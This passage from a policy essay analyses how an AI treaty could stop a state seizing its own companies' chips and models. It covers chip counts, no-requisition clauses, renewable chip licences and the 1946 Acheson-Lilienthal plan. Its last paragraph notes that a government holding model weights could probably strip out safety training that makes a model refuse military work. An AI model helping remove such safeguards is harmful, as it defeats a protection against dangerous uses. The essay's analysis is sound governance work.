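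An agreement that counts only what the state owns or contracts for requires less intrusive inspections, because inspectors can work largely from budgets and contracts. But it leaves the reserve of private capacity almost unchanged. The government could cut its count from 10,000 chips to 5,000 by cancelling its rental contract, and it could still seize just as many chips as before. Negotiators could tighten the rule by adopting the nuclear Additional Protocol's test of whether a state funds, authorises or controls the work. They would then have to decide whether a subsidy, a security clearance or an informal request amounts to control.

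Exempting companies from the count in return for declaration, inspection and limits also removes no chips. It helps by restricting which models a government could seize and by warning partners sooner. If the company has obeyed a training limit, it has no new frontier model for the government to take. Inspectors in the data centres would notice a takeover on the first day. Partners would then have about 212 days before the state could finish the model in the example, but perhaps six weeks or less before the army was running one of the company's older models.

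Older models are a weak point in all four designs. A count of chips gives the same result for a company with a near-frontier model and a company with none. An agreement would therefore need separate rules for models, such as a duty to declare the strongest ones and restrictions on further training. Nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model, so preventing a dangerous model from being trained is much better than taking it away later.

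For a territorial renunciation, the best of these designs seems to be a full register with inspection and limits on training, but no cap on private chips. A cap would add little unless it were very low. Stretching the example's training run to a year would require cutting the state's reachable chips to about 25,000, fewer than the domestic company alone owns. Few industrial states would accept that, and it would give partners only seven or eight more months.

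A narrow renunciation allows no such compromise, because companies remain free to do frontier work. Partners would have to either count the share of corporate capacity that the state could reach, which would cause disputes, or accept that the state had given up very little.

### Can a state promise not to seize its own companies?

A renouncing government might offer a no-requisition clause, promising never to take control of private AI chips, models or staff. It could later change its law to allow this, as Britain did in a single day to take control of British Steel. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that change would not excuse breaking the treaty, but an international court would rule too late to stop the army from seizing a data centre.

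The clause could still be useful, because it would make the seizure itself a violation. Partners would not have to prove that the government wanted a frontier model. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, saw the same advantage in letting only an international body mine uranium. If others could mine it lawfully, inspectors would find it very difficult to tell whether a mine was serving an unlawful purpose. Under the international monopoly, any other mine would be a danger signal, whatever its owner intended.

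Governments sometimes have good reasons to take over a company. It may be insolvent or unsafe, or a hostile owner may be stripping its assets. If the clause allowed for these cases, a government could use them as a pretext. Negotiators might instead let the government act in an emergency but require it to tell its partners within hours and let the inspectors stay in the building. Even then, the clause would not cover a company that did what officials wanted without being ordered to.

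Notice periods have a similar weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the MIRI draft requires 12 months. During that year the departing state would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the council approved, or permanently disable them. A government that obeyed would have very little left to seize, so one preparing for war would be more likely to seize first and give notice later, if at all. Scher and colleagues accept that withdrawal is hard to prevent and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

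### Keys, staff and owners abroad

Physical arrangements are harder to repeal than laws. Scher and colleagues mention several that states could add to their draft agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could require a licence that several countries had to renew. Or states could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner's state withdrew from the agreement.

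Renewable licences look especially promising because their length limits how much a state could do after a seizure. If each licence lasts 30 days and partners stop renewing as soon as the government takes over, the government's 65,000 chips could complete only about a fifth of the example's run before they stopped, even if it had finished all its preparations in secret. With a seven-day licence, they could complete about a twentieth.

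The locks would have to withstand a government that held the chips and had months to work on them. Current chips are not that secure. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, although they hope that owners could refit existing chips in one or two. The renouncing state would also run a serious risk, since a partner could threaten to switch off its data centres during an unrelated trade dispute. Dividing the power among several custodians would reduce this risk. If renewal needed approval from any three of five custodians, one hostile partner could not stop the chips, and the host could not keep them running alone.

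Keeping staff abroad is a weaker safeguard. A government cannot easily conscript researchers who live in another country, but they may come home voluntarily if their country is attacked. They may also preserve skills that inspectors at home never see, as German submarine designers did in the Netherlands in the 1920s. The arrangement would reassure partners only if the host country inspected the researchers' work too.

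Shared ownership gives partners information and a financial interest, but not possession. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, which enriched uranium in France. Iran fell out with France after its 1979 revolution and never received enriched uranium from the plant. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have had more success with Urenco, whose enrichment work they have supervised together under a treaty signed in 1970. None of them has seized the plant on its own soil. But they are close allies, and none has faced a crisis that would tempt it to do so, so Urenco is weak evidence of what a government would do in one.

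In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller discusses a harsher form of reassurance, deliberately leaving AI facilities open to attack. A rival has less reason to fear a state's future behaviour if it can punish that behaviour. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. A state with only three large data centres would already be vulnerable. It may therefore find it easier than a great power to convince others that they could punish it for seizing AI companies, although its own citizens might worry about being exposed to attack.

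Mueller also argues that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. A steady supply of new chips, maintenance and access to foreign models are all rewards of this kind. They would give the government a reason to leave its companies alone in ordinary years, when it would otherwise take control of them in small steps.

### The 1946 plan for national seizure

Barnard and colleagues did not expect any promise to hold in a grave enough crisis. A State Department committee had appointed the five consultants in January 1946 to study the control of atomic energy. Three were executives at Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company, and a fourth, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. People usually call their work *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, and David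 Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail if dangerous work stayed under national control. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. States and companies could still do most research, produce medical and industrial isotopes, and eventually run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority, which would first "denature" it (treat it to make it unsuitable for bombs).

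*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the countries that hosted them. A United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". The report therefore called for the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none gained a strategic advantage. If one state seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs. Stockpiles would be as small as practical, so seizing one would yield little usable material. The report adds that a seizure would clearly signal warlike intent, and that other nations could respond alone or together.

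This plan has a large advantage over a no-requisition clause because it does not rely on the host state's law or good faith. But the outcome still depends on how other states respond. If they also took over the plants on their territory, the arms race would resume, though nobody would have much of a lead.

The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union opposed it. One difficulty was the transition, because the existing plants were all in the United States. The consultants told their own government that it would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during that period, and other countries could read this too. An AI version would have the same problem, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and keep much of it in the United States. Until other countries had large data centres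 of their own, the United States would gain most if the agreement collapsed.

Chips suit the 1946 plan fairly well, since they are physical and an international body could own them. If it spread the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents evenly among ten countries, a state that seized its share would have two million against the others' eighteen million, and could not expect to stay ahead for long. But at the chip speed assumed in the worked example, two million chips could complete that example's run in about four and a half days. Spreading chips would therefore protect states against domination by one of them much better than against a particular dangerous model. If the danger were that anyone built such a model, the plan would make things worse by giving ten governments the means to do it.

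The plan does not suit model weights. A country hosting a tenth of the world's plutonium could seize only that tenth, but a data centre that runs a model normally holds all of its weights, so every host could seize a complete copy. An international body would have to spread the chips widely while keeping its strongest models in very few places, and it would need another way to protect those models from the governments there.

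Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium, but the consultants also relied on it for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade. The nearest equivalent in AI is safety training that makes a model refuse military work. A government with the weights could probably remove much of that training, so negotiators should not count a model as harmless just because it currently refuses such work.
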